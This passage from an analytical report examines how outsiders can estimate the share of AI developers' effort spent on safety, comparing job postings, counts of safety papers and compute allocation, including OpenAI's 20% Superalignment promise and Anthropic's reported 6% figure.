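An outsider could correct the distortion by dividing that ratio by three, but would need to know the hiring rates and how long jobs take to fill, which companies rarely publish. The ratio can also be distorted in the other direction if a safety team grows slowly or fills its jobs quickly. Safety and alignment jobs are 4% of Anthropic's openings, so if the distortion could be as large as threefold in either direction, the people doing that work could make up anywhere from about 1.4% to 12% of its staff.

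The formula also adds growth and departures. A safety team of 100 that grows by 50% a year and loses 10% of its people has the same 30 openings as one that grows by 10% and loses 50%. A high safety share of postings can therefore mean that the safety team is growing quickly or that many of its people are leaving.

Anthropic's hires have differed in makeup from its staff, although the available example covers junior technical employees rather than safety staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company has been hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions as its use of AI agents has grown. Entry-level technical jobs fell from nearly 30% of hires to 9% after March 2025, and from about 21% of headcount to 14%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays the Guardian's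 coverage. An estimate of their share of staff based on hires would have been well too high at the start and well too low at the end. Differences in how long jobs take to fill would add to this gap, because these figures count only completed hires.

### What the list of openings leaves out

The formula counts each posting as one job, but a company can leave a general advert up and hire from it repeatedly. OpenAI's plan to add about 3,500 employees between March and the end of 2026 required about 370 hires a month, not counting replacements for people who left. If each of its roughly 700 postings led to one hire, OpenAI would have had to fill the entire list every two months. Yet FirstIn found that a posting for a researcher in robustness and safety training had been open for 3.2 years. FirstIn suggests that roles stay open for months because the hiring bar is high, the pay is wrong or nobody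 accepts the offer. At a company growing this fast, it is at least as plausible that the posting is a standing advert for many hires.

If the developer in the example advertised its 30 safety openings in 15 postings and gave every other opening its own posting, safety's share would drop from 14% to 7%. Campus recruitment can have a similar effect, since a developer may hire a whole group of graduates through one advert. Wu and colleagues found that campus postings made up nearly 20% of open engineering roles at the Chinese developers they studied.

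Safety roles that a company never fills have the opposite effect, because they raise the safety share of postings without adding anyone to the staff. An outsider who sees an advert disappear can't tell whether the company hired someone or gave up.

Companies also fill some positions without advertising them. They invite well-known researchers to join, move existing employees between teams and buy start-ups for their staff. This probably matters more for narrow safety research than for content moderation or sales, because researchers in a small field tend to know one another. A developer could transfer enough people from other research to double its alignment team without posting any jobs.

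Safety duties inside general roles are also easy to miss. For example, an advert for the kind of software engineer Rohin Shah's team at Google DeepMind wants might look like any other engineering job. Reading full descriptions instead of titles catches some of these roles.

When a developer is part of a larger company, the parent advertises some of the relevant jobs. Google's existing sales force sells Gemini, so Denain and Hutcheson could learn little about sales from Google DeepMind's postings. Wu and colleagues excluded the AI teams of ByteDance and Alibaba from their comparison of commercial strategies for the same reason.

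Safety jobs can be split this way too. *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, lists salaries for safety jobs at several technology companies, including a child-safety analyst at Anthropic and a strategist for child and family safety policy at Google. If Google advertises the strategist job centrally, a count of the jobs on Google DeepMind's page will miss it, while the similar job at Anthropic is counted for Anthropic.

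The missing sales roles also shorten the parent-funded developer's list, which raises the share of every other kind of job on it. In the May 2026 figures, safety and alignment made up 9% of openings at Google DeepMind and 4% at Anthropic. Anthropic's list included 130 sales roles, 43 in finance and 25 in legal and compliance. Without those jobs, Anthropic's share would be about 8%, so most of Google DeepMind's apparent lead comes from jobs that Google may advertise elsewhere.

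xAI's total is inflated for a different reason. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 openings there for people who produce or label training data, work that the other three developers tend to outsource or advertise less openly.

### Changes within one company

Postings are much better for following one company over time than for comparing companies, because many of the faults above stay roughly constant from year to year. If a developer usually hires three people through each safety posting, a doubling of safety postings still suggests a doubling of safety hiring, even though outsiders don't know the number of hires. The rise in sales roles at Anthropic and OpenAI is convincing because it is measured within each company and is too large for small changes in hiring habits to explain.

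Job descriptions can also show that a company plans a new kind of work before there is a team to count. One of the openings Axios found at Anthropic was for an analyst to enforce its rules on radiological and nuclear harms, and OpenAI was looking for a researcher on biological and chemical risks at a salary of $295,000 to $445,000. Such postings are good evidence of what a company wants done, but a single posting doesn't show how many people will do it.

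Tracking safety hiring requires the number of safety openings as well as their share of all openings. InternetUA reported that, according to LinkedIn's chief executive, vacancies related to AI safety had risen 91% in a year across the job market, while those for experts who install AI at customers' sites had risen 226%. At a developer that followed both trends, safety openings would nearly double but still fall relative to openings for installation experts.

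## Counting safety papers

Papers show some of the work a developer's researchers have finished, whereas job postings show what work the developer wants done. Outsiders can collect papers, sort them by topic and count them years later. The share of papers about safety depends both on how much safety research a company does and on what it lets its researchers publish.

Four studies have counted safety papers from developers or the wider field. Delaney and colleagues (2024) counted those from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies with six American universities. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), Lennart Finke used a language model to classify three developers' publications from their titles. A public tracker released in 2026 covers the papers accepted since 2019 at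 three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

Anyone counting safety papers has to choose where to look for them, decide which organisation to credit for a joint paper, sort the papers by topic, count or weight them, and divide by a total. The four studies differ at almost every step, so their results can't be compared directly.

### Where to look

Delaney and colleagues searched for papers from January 2022 to July 2024. They read through the three companies' websites by hand and used a program to search arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, for titles with certain safety terms. They ended up with 80 papers.

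Some people quote 61 instead, which was the count in the first version of the study. A bug in the code had excluded relevant arXiv papers, and the corrected version, released in September 2024, included 31% more papers. The error did not affect the main conclusion. Both versions list the same three topics as neglected by companies and likely to stay so: interactions between several AI systems, systems designed to be safe from the start, and "model organisms", which are deliberately flawed models built for study.

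The corrected list still had gaps. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post about the study, Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, said the study had missed about half of the company's interpretability work. Conmy listed three missing papers and two more that would qualify under a looser definition. Delaney replied that the papers' titles didn't contain the search terms and that the company's website didn't link to the papers. Adding them only because a reader had noticed them would have treated the companies unequally.

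Five more papers would raise the total by just 6%, but they could change a comparison between companies. Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers, which leaves five for Google DeepMind and OpenAI together. (Their corrected count for the topic is 19, so the 17 is probably left over from an earlier draft.)

Conmy also questioned what counts as a paper. Anthropic's website lists its "Circuits Updates", informal notes on interpretability work in progress, as papers, so Delaney and colleagues counted them. They did not count blog posts of a similar standard by Google DeepMind's researchers. Delaney said the study let each company decide what counted as a paper. That rule is easy to apply, but it gives a higher count to companies with looser standards.

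Strauss and colleagues took most of their papers from OpenAlex, an open database of research. OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic and leaves out work that a company publishes only on its own site, so they added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They did not do the same for Meta, and say their sample probably understates companies' impact as a result.

The conference tracker has the most uniform collection, since every author faces the same reviewers. But it leaves out arXiv and other preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts, which its creators describe as a large part of safety work. This leaves some topics thinly covered. Only nine of its 2,328 safety papers are about AI control (ways to use a model safely even if it has harmful goals), and only five are about model organisms.

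### Who gets credit for a joint paper

Many safety papers have authors from several organisations. Suppose a paper has ten authors: seven at a university, including the first author, two at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI. How much credit each organisation gets for the paper depends on the counting rule.

| Rule | University | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author's employer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
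| Every author's employer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Split by number of authors | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Delaney and colleagues used the first rule, but also credited a company with any paper on its own website. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors. If an author listed two employers, the researchers counted only one, favoring the 11 institutions in their study over any others.

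The tracker's results show how much the rule matters. Its creators searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for mentions of listed safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and found a connection in about 600. They then ranked the organisations in two ways.

MATS, a fellowship programme for new safety researchers, appeared to have led the most papers, with 48, followed by the Montreal research institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Companies ranked highest when the count included every paper with at least one author from the organisation: Google DeepMind had 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Google DeepMind therefore appeared to have led only about two-fifths of the safety papers its staff helped to write. The tracker's creators explain that company researchers often co-author or mentor work led by others.

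Some of MATS's and Mila's lead in the first ranking comes from how the tracker assigned papers. It credited fellowship programmes even when a paper mentioned them only in the acknowledgments. It also credited non-corporate organisations more readily than companies. Mila received credit for some papers that its members had only co-written or mentored, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not.

Splitting credit for each paper among its authors is probably the best of these rules for estimating how much a company works on safety. An employee who advises a student for an hour a week may be listed as an author, and giving the company full credit for that paper would greatly overstate its effort. Counting only papers that the company led would leave out the advice.

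### What makes it a safety paper

Delaney and colleagues read each paper's title and abstract, and the rest of the paper if they were unsure. They assigned each paper one topic and used a language model to check their choices. Human feedback was the largest topic with 31 papers, followed by interpretability with 19, robustness (keeping a model reliable in unfamiliar or hostile conditions) with 10 and safety evaluations with 9. The other 11 papers were spread across five smaller topics. The team found no papers on AI control or on interactions between AI systems.

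Human review caught some of the model's mistakes. Conmy noticed that the model had labelled two unrelated papers as interpretability, and Delaney replied that the reviewers had already moved both to other topics.

Strauss and colleagues had too many papers to read, so they first kept only those whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "bias", "evaluation" or "testing", which removed about half. They then used an OpenAI model to screen the rest, which removed most of them and left 1,178. This step would be hard to repeat exactly because they identify the model as o3-mini in one place, o4-mini in another and GPT-4o-mini in a third.

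Strauss and colleagues use the category "safety and reliability", which is much broader than safety research in the narrow sense and includes ethics and bias, privacy, and policy. The tracker excludes fairness from its safety class and has a separate class for truthfulness and reliability. A paper on why chatbots invent facts would probably fall within Strauss and colleagues' category but not the tracker's safety class.

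Using the companies' own labels would avoid these judgements, but the companies sort their posts by different criteria. In October 2026 OpenAI's research index filed a post on detecting misaligned behaviour in its frontier models under "Security". The safety page of OpenAI's *Newsroom* included new protections for teenagers and the launch of a cybersecurity model. A count of the posts on that page would mix broad safety work with product news.

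Even when safety research is defined generously, few papers cover the more routine kinds of safety work. Strauss and colleagues found only four on moderation and filtering among all the papers they reviewed, though companies have whole teams for these tasks. A count of papers therefore measures narrow safety research much better than broad safety work.

### Dividing by a total

Delaney and colleagues counted only safety papers, so their percentages describe how companies divide their safety research among topics. For example, the 24% for interpretability is a share of the 80 safety papers. Readers can't calculate from this study what share of the three companies' papers is about safety.

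Strauss and colleagues found 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Of these, 1,178 (12.5%) were safety and reliability papers. The share was higher at companies than at universities, whether they counted whole papers or split credit for each paper among its authors.

| | Safety and reliability papers | Other generative AI papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, whole papers | 383 | 2,157 | 15.1% |
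| Universities, whole papers | 795 | 6,104 | 11.5% |
| Companies, split by author | 255 | 1,272 | 16.7% |
| Universities, split by author | 438 | 3,140 | 12.2% |

Strauss and colleagues label the larger numbers "all generative AI", but those numbers sum to 9,439 only with the safety papers included as an addition. Taking the label literally and dividing 383 by 2,157 would give the companies a safety share of 17.8% instead of 15.1%.

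The companies' average mostly reflects Google's papers. After the split by author, Google DeepMind, which in this study includes the rest of Google, has 969 of the companies' 1,527 papers. Microsoft has 369, Meta and OpenAI have 64 each, and Anthropic has 62. Whether all or none of Anthropic's papers were about safety would change the average by at most about four percentage points, so readers can learn almost nothing about Anthropic from it.

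The tracker has the largest total, 55,794 accepted papers, of which 4.2% are about safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (9 of 2,701 papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 of 11,979), before that year's NeurIPS. These figures are for the whole field, since the tracker doesn't count each company's total papers, but they are still a useful benchmark. If a developer's safety share only doubled over those years, it grew much more slowly than the share at the conferences.

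Most of that growth came from outside the established safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were connected to an organisation or funder on the tracker's list, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026.

### Anthropic's falling share

Of the four studies, only Finke's estimates a safety share for each developer and follows it over time. Finke collected 59 posts published on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025 and 86 published on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025. For Google DeepMind, Finke used 233 papers from an index that starts in 2023.

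Google's Gemini model estimated from each title the probability that the piece was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted the piece as safety research if the safety probability rounded up to one, and then fitted a curve to each company's results. Rounding simplifies the count but discards information. Ten titles that each had a 40% chance of being about safety would add nothing to the count, although about four of them probably belong there.

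The safety share fell at Anthropic, in what Finke called a "very robust downwards trend". It rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023, and that people who judged Anthropic and OpenAI only by their current output might rank them equally.

The number of posts is small for such a comparison. Anthropic's 86 posts average about 17 a year, so in a simple count for one year, a safety share of 50% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points at 90% confidence. Finke's curve reduces this error by also using data from neighbouring years, but the ranges for the three companies still overlapped or nearly did.

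Finke acknowledged other weaknesses. Getting a paper onto a list is easier than getting a post onto a company's main site, and OpenAI seemed more selective about its posts than Anthropic. Anthropic's safety research might also have stayed the same while the teams behind products such as Claude Code began to publish more.

Readers raised three further objections. The first was that Finke's program had missed much of Anthropic's safety research, because the company publishes many posts only on a separate alignment blog. One reader listed 15 examples, including posts on subliminal learning (how a model can pass on traits through seemingly unrelated data) and on testing whether models are honest. Finke agreed that a second version should include the blog, and published Gemini's classifications so that others could check them.

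This objection weakens the finding about Anthropic most, because most of the listed posts date from 2025, near the end of the supposed decline. If Anthropic's main site had 30 posts that year and 10 were about safety, the safety share would be 33%. Adding 13 safety posts from the alignment blog would raise it to 53%. The real numbers may differ, but an omission of this size could produce much or all of a downward trend.

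The second objection was that Google DeepMind does a lot of scientific research that has little to do with language models, on subjects such as protein structure. It can publish this work without helping competitors. These papers add to its total, so its safety share looks low compared with that of companies that do little science.

The same reader also said that none of these developers publishes most of its research on making language models more capable. The reader thought the important question was how much of the work on frontier language models goes to safety, and that no one could answer it from published papers. Finke asked whether it would be enough to filter out the unrelated research, and expected companies to publish at least their successful results after six months or so. The reader disagreed, saying that developers rarely share anything that would improve frontier models, while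 many still publish safety work, even when it is commercially useful.

If the reader is right, the percentages for all three developers are higher than the share of effort they put into safety. But withholding capabilities research does not by itself explain a decline. If Anthropic had always withheld the same proportion of that research, its safety share of publications would be too high every year but would still follow changes in its effort. The decline would be misleading only if Anthropic had changed what it publishes or where, and the separate blog is a change in where it publishes.

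### Selective publication

An example with two imaginary companies shows how large the distortion can be. Each puts 10% of its research effort into safety, and publishes 60% of its safety results and 10% of its capabilities results. The first company spends the other 90% of its effort on capabilities. The second spends 60% on capabilities and 30% on science, and publishes 60% of its science results. If every unit of effort produces one result that could become a paper, they publish the following.

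| Research | Share published | First company: effort | First company: papers | Second company: effort | Second company: papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 60% | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Capabilities | 10% | 90 | 9 | 60 | 6 |
| Science | 60% | 0 | 0 | 30 | 18 |
| Total | | 100 | 15 | 100 | 30 |
| Safety share | | 10% | 40% | 10% | 20% |

Safety makes up 40% of the first company's papers and 20% of the second's, though both devote 10% of their effort to it. The share of papers therefore overstates the share of effort by a factor of four at the first company and two at the second.

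Removing the science papers, as Finke suggested, helps only partly. The second company would then have 6 safety papers out of 12, or 50%, against the first company's 40%. This ranks the companies correctly, because safety is 14% of the second company's effort outside science and 10% of the first's. But both percentages are still far above the actual shares of effort. Strauss and colleagues applied a similar filter, keeping only papers that mentioned terms such as "language model" or "transformer", and their results also overstate safety's share.

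A change in what a company publishes can also be mistaken for a change in its research. Even if the first company's researchers kept doing the same work, safety would rise from 40% to 57% of its papers if it began to publish only 5% of its capabilities results. If it instead halved the share of its safety results that it publishes, to 30%, safety would fall to 25% of its papers.

Outsiders could correct this distortion if they knew the publication rates, but they don't. The first company publishes six safety papers for every nine on capabilities, and it is six times as likely to publish a safety result as a capabilities result. Dividing the six by six gives one unit of safety effort for every nine of capabilities, which is the correct ratio.

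Publication rates probably differ between safety topics as well. Delaney and colleagues point out that robustness research can help attackers get around a model's defences, so companies have a reason to keep it private, while interpretability is less risky to publish. Robustness may therefore make up more than 13% of the companies' safety research. Delaney and colleagues also mention other reasons for not publishing, including commercial secrecy, national security and the effort of writing a paper.

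### Changes in publication policy

The best-documented change is at Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The report relied on seven current and former scientists there (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The company had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Nolan, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026). Google DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing research.

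These rules could raise or lower the safety share of Google DeepMind's papers. Commercially valuable techniques are mostly capabilities research, so restricting their publication should raise the share. But the restrictions reportedly affected some safety-related work too. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that the company had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Finke also knew safety researchers at Google DeepMind who seemed to find it harder to get permission to publish.

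An embargo also temporarily distorts the figures when it starts. Suppose a developer publishes 5 safety papers and 10 capabilities papers every six months, then starts delaying half of the capabilities papers by six months. For the first six months it publishes five of each, and the safety share rises from 33% to 50%. After that the delayed papers come out, and the share returns to 33%. A study whose data ended with those first six months would report a large increase in safety research.

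Google DeepMind's output had begun to fall before the reported changes. Strauss and colleagues found that the number of generative AI papers it published dropped steeply between 2023 and 2024. They suggest that the company may have been deliberately publishing less, and that it was also shifting from pure research to its Gemini product. Their counts also fell for Microsoft and several universities, so some of the drop may reflect a delay in adding recent papers to the database, which could lower the count for every institution.

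More recent reports suggest that secrecy has spread. In January 2026, Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* described companies withholding research they might once have shared. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what outside evaluators could publish about their models, because they worried about trade secrets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the month before that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their editorial independence.

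Those negotiations concern reports by outsiders, so they don't directly affect a count of the companies' own papers, but they do show that companies can have reasons not to publish safety results. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. A company's own researchers may face the same problem when they write about dangerous capabilities.

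### What better counting could repair

Strauss and colleagues split each paper among its authors, which solves the problem of counting papers written jointly by several organizations. This weighting does not measure effort, because a paper by two people at OpenAI and one by 100 people there each count as one paper.

Outsiders who want to measure effort could count authors instead of papers. Suppose a developer publishes one safety paper with 4 authors and one report on a new model with 196. Safety makes up half of its papers but 2% of its authorships. The share of authorships may be closer to the division of work, but it depends heavily on how companies decide whom to list. A model report may name everyone who contributed for even a week, and some of the 196 may have worked on the model's safety tests. Author lists also don't show how long each person spent on the project.

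Counting citations instead of papers gives more weight to work that other researchers use, and it makes the developers look far more important. In the study by Strauss and colleagues, OpenAI's papers averaged 278 citations and Google DeepMind's 72, while the universities' averaged 22. In safety and reliability research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities.

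But a single paper can change a citation count. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to omit OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations. They counted 17,709 citations for OpenAI, so including the paper would have raised that figure by about 73%. Researchers also disagree about whether work on human feedback is safety research, so how they classify this one paper could determine whether most of OpenAI's citations are for safety research.

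Citations also take years to build up, which puts recent work at a disadvantage. They measure influence rather than effort, so a method that helps others build products may be cited more than a careful study of a rare danger, even if the study took longer.

Finke thought a better version of the study would use preprints instead of blog posts. This would put companies on a more equal footing, allow comparisons with developers that keep no tidy list of their research, and include many papers that never reach a conference. It would still miss work that a company publishes only on its own website, including some posts on Anthropic's alignment blog. A preprint search can also miss relevant papers, as the one by Delaney and colleagues did.

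Stein-Perlman called counting papers crude because it ignores their quality and can miss valuable work that isn't a paper. Quality is harder to include because judging it takes experts. Finke considered the Future of Life Institute's scorecard, which relies on experts, a much better version of the same exercise.

None of these methods can count research that a company never published. A developer could report how many research projects it finished in each area and how many led to a paper, which would supply the missing information without revealing any results.

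## Measuring the share of compute that goes to safety

A measurement of compute can include research that a developer never publishes, because the experiments for it still use chips.

Compute also limits how quickly researchers can work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work. In the model he uses, progress in AI software is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so halving a company's compute while keeping the same researchers would slow progress by about 27%. The model describes research that makes AI more capable, and much safety research needs less compute. But a safety team that tests its methods on frontier models faces the same constraint.

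Companies can reassign compute more easily than they can reassign staff. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. A company may need months to hire a safety team but could give an existing team more chips within days, so a change in priorities may show up in compute before staff numbers.

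The size of the share also matters to anyone who wants to raise it, because the extra compute has to be taken from other uses. Gan models a developer that starts with 50% of its compute in capabilities research, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers, and asks whether the extra should come from capabilities research or from serving customers. The answer depends partly on the starting split, so a regulator would need to know the developer's actual split.

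### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can estimate a developer's total compute much better than the part that goes to safety. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates all the compute that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceX's AI business (formerly xAI) use for research, training and serving customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that these estimates differ from estimates of the chips each developer owns because some developers mostly rent their chips from cloud companies.

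Cloud companies can see a little more. According to research that Gan cites, they can tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. They would find it much harder to tell safety research from capabilities research. A team training a model to deceive people in order to study deception could use the same kind of chip for the same number of hours as a team training a similar model to write better code.

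The safety share of compute therefore has to come from the developer, or from someone the developer gives inside access. Outsiders can multiply that share by an estimate of total compute to estimate how much compute goes to safety, then multiply the result by the price of chip time to estimate its cost in dollars.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety compute in July 2023. It announced a Superalignment team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this problem over the next four years.

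Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Leike's criticism that the company had a lot more to do on safety and said it was committed to doing it. In July 2024, US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the 20% promise. Altman then wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company.

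Altman presented this as the previous year's promise, but it changed both what counted as safety work and the total compute it was measured against. The original promise covered a narrow kind of safety research, on controlling superintelligent AI, while "safety efforts across the whole company" could include misuse filters and much else. The original total was the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the new wording gave no date.

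Even the original wording allowed very different amounts of compute. Suppose a developer makes the same promise when it has secured 100,000 chips. It uses 100,000 chips in the first year, and the number doubles each year after that. The table shows how many chips the safety team would get each year, and their share of the chips in use.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
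|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the original chips, for all four years | 20,000 (20%) | 20,000 (10%) | 20,000 (5%) | 20,000 (2.5%) |
| One year's use of a fifth of the original chips, spread over four years | 5,000 (5%) | 5,000 (2.5%) | 5,000 (1.3%) | 5,000 (0.6%) |
| A fifth of all chips in use each year | 20,000 (20%) | 40,000 (20%) | 80,000 (20%) | 160,000 (20%) |

The last row fits Altman's 2024 wording better than it fits the original. By the fourth year, it would give safety 32 times as many chips as the middle row would.

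To check the promise, an outsider would also have needed to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and whether "secured" included chips it had ordered but not received. The promise also had no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could have provided very little at first and caught up by July 2027. Fortune's report is good evidence that the team was short of compute in its first ten months, but it could not show that OpenAI had broken a four-year promise. The promise became even harder to check after OpenAI closed the team, because outsiders no longer knew whose compute to count.

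Outsiders could check a developer's promise to use compute for safety if it gave an amount in chip-hours for each year, defined the work that counts as safety and named someone to verify it.

### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development (R&D) between 13 and 20 July went to safety.

According to IT之家, Anthropic excluded work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers, the models that screen for misuse. Anthropic therefore considers the 6% a conservative estimate.

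Leaving out mixed work could greatly lower the measured safety share. If a developer uses 6% of its R&D compute purely for safety and another 10% for work that serves both safety and other goals, its safety share is 6% under Anthropic's rule. It would be 11% if half of the mixed work counted, and 16% if all of it did. Reinforcement learning from human feedback alone could easily account for several percentage points.

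News outlets disagree about what a second figure from the same week, 12%, measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven R&D, meaning research that AI systems carry out. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven R&D made up about 12% of all R&D compute, in which case the figure doesn't measure safety's share of anything.

Both outlets give the same 6%, and either version of the 12% is arithmetically possible. If IT之家 is right, AI-driven work used at most about half of Anthropic's R&D compute, because 12% of a larger share would exceed the 6% that went to safety in total. Anyone who quotes the 12% as a safety share should mention the disagreement.

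Anthropic published the split alongside an index of how much of its R&D work AI does. To build the index, it sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the lowest level. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. Measuring a compute share requires knowing what the chips were used for. A sample of tasks would not be enough, because one task may need a single chip for a few minutes and another may need thousands for weeks.

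#### What one week can show

The 6% figure is good evidence that purely safety-related research took a small part of Anthropic's R&D compute that week, but weak evidence about the rest of the year, because the share changes as large training runs start and stop.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of R&D compute a week. A big training run takes 50, other capabilities research takes 44 and safety takes 6. When the run ends, managers divide its 50 units among the remaining projects in proportion to what they already have. Safety's share doubles to 12% without any change in the company's priorities. Safety testing before a release could also raise the share for a week or two.

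A measurement covering one week can't show a trend. To show one, Anthropic would have to repeat the measurement with the same definitions, preferably over a whole quarter so that training runs and release dates affect the result less. In its account of the measurements, Anthropic says it expects its numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together.

Anthropic's 6% and OpenAI's 20% are not comparable, because OpenAI promised a fraction of all the compute it had secured by one date, while Anthropic measured a fraction of one week's R&D compute. Safety's share of all Anthropic's compute would be smaller than 6%. Gan notes that, according to one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If R&D took 73% of Anthropic's compute in that week of July, safety's 6% of R&D would be about 4.4% of the total.

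The two companies have since published another internal measurement, this time of capabilities. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's figures for pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, gave Anthropic's figures in response. Outsiders can use both sets of figures to follow progress in AI, but not to work out how either company divides its compute.

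### A standard definition of capabilities work

Anthropic considers its measurements prototypes, and IT之家 reports that comparing developers still requires common methods and independent verification. A common method starts with a definition that every company would apply the same way.

Westover and Sheffield proposed one in November 2026. Because they want to limit "capabilities activities", they define those and treat safety as part of what is left over. They set themselves three requirements:

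- a limit on these activities should substantially slow AI progress
- it should still do so if companies change or redescribe their work to get around it
- reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity

The simplest definition that meets all three would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one because it lets companies use the rest of their compute to make AI safer and lets them keep serving the public, which spreads both power and information about what the models can do. Their definition excludes "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping one or both exclusions if they caused too many disputes. Without the safety exclusion, nobody could calculate a safety share from the results.

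Their preference for over-counting capabilities follows from the purpose of the limit. An auditor who wrongly classifies a safety project as capabilities work uses up a little of the company's allowance, while the opposite mistake lets the company speed up AI progress with compute that the limit was supposed to cover.

Westover and Sheffield's approach leaves doubtful compute out of the safety share, so it produces a minimum. Suppose 80% of a developer's R&D compute clearly goes to capabilities, 6% clearly goes to safety, and the other 14% is doubtful. Their approach would give a safety share of 6%, while counting the doubtful compute as safety would give 20%. The lower figure is harder to inflate, but it could be unfair to a developer whose safety researchers mostly work on the main product. At Google DeepMind, for example, Rohin Shah's team builds safety improvements into Gemini, and some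 of that work might also make Gemini more capable.

Westover and Sheffield also say that how an activity is classified hardly matters if it uses very little compute. This makes sense when the goal is to limit capabilities research, which includes enormous training runs. But the safety share may consist mostly of small projects. Fifty projects that each use 0.1% of R&D compute add up to 5%, nearly as much as Anthropic's whole safety share. A reliable estimate of the safety share would therefore require classifying small projects as carefully as large ones.

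### From chip records to a published share

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. A week later, Dean and Larsen described how such a system could work.

#### Recording and weighting the work

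Dean and Larsen propose that each company first record everything that runs on its chips in a single database. The company would measure use in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processing unit, the main type of AI chip. For a research job, the record would include the person responsible, the type of chip, the time, and the code and data. It would also identify any AI agent that started the job and any jobs or agents that the job started. For customer use, the company would record the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the results feed into later training.

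The company would then convert the hours into a common unit, because a new chip can do far more in an hour than an old one. Dean and Larsen suggest using hours on Nvidia's H100 chip as the unit. Suppose safety researchers have 1,000 older chips and capabilities researchers have 1,000 newer ones, each three times as powerful. The safety researchers have 50% of the GPU-hours but only 25% of the compute. Without the conversion, a company could raise its reported safety share by giving its oldest chips to the safety team.

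#### Classifying it

AI systems and people would next sort the recorded jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Anthropic's 6% figure is based on much the same rule. Dean and Larsen count idle chips separately, including spares, chips that are down and new equipment not yet in use.

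They give an invented example of the result.

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% |
| Serving customers, not used for training | 19% |
| Serving customers, results used for training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

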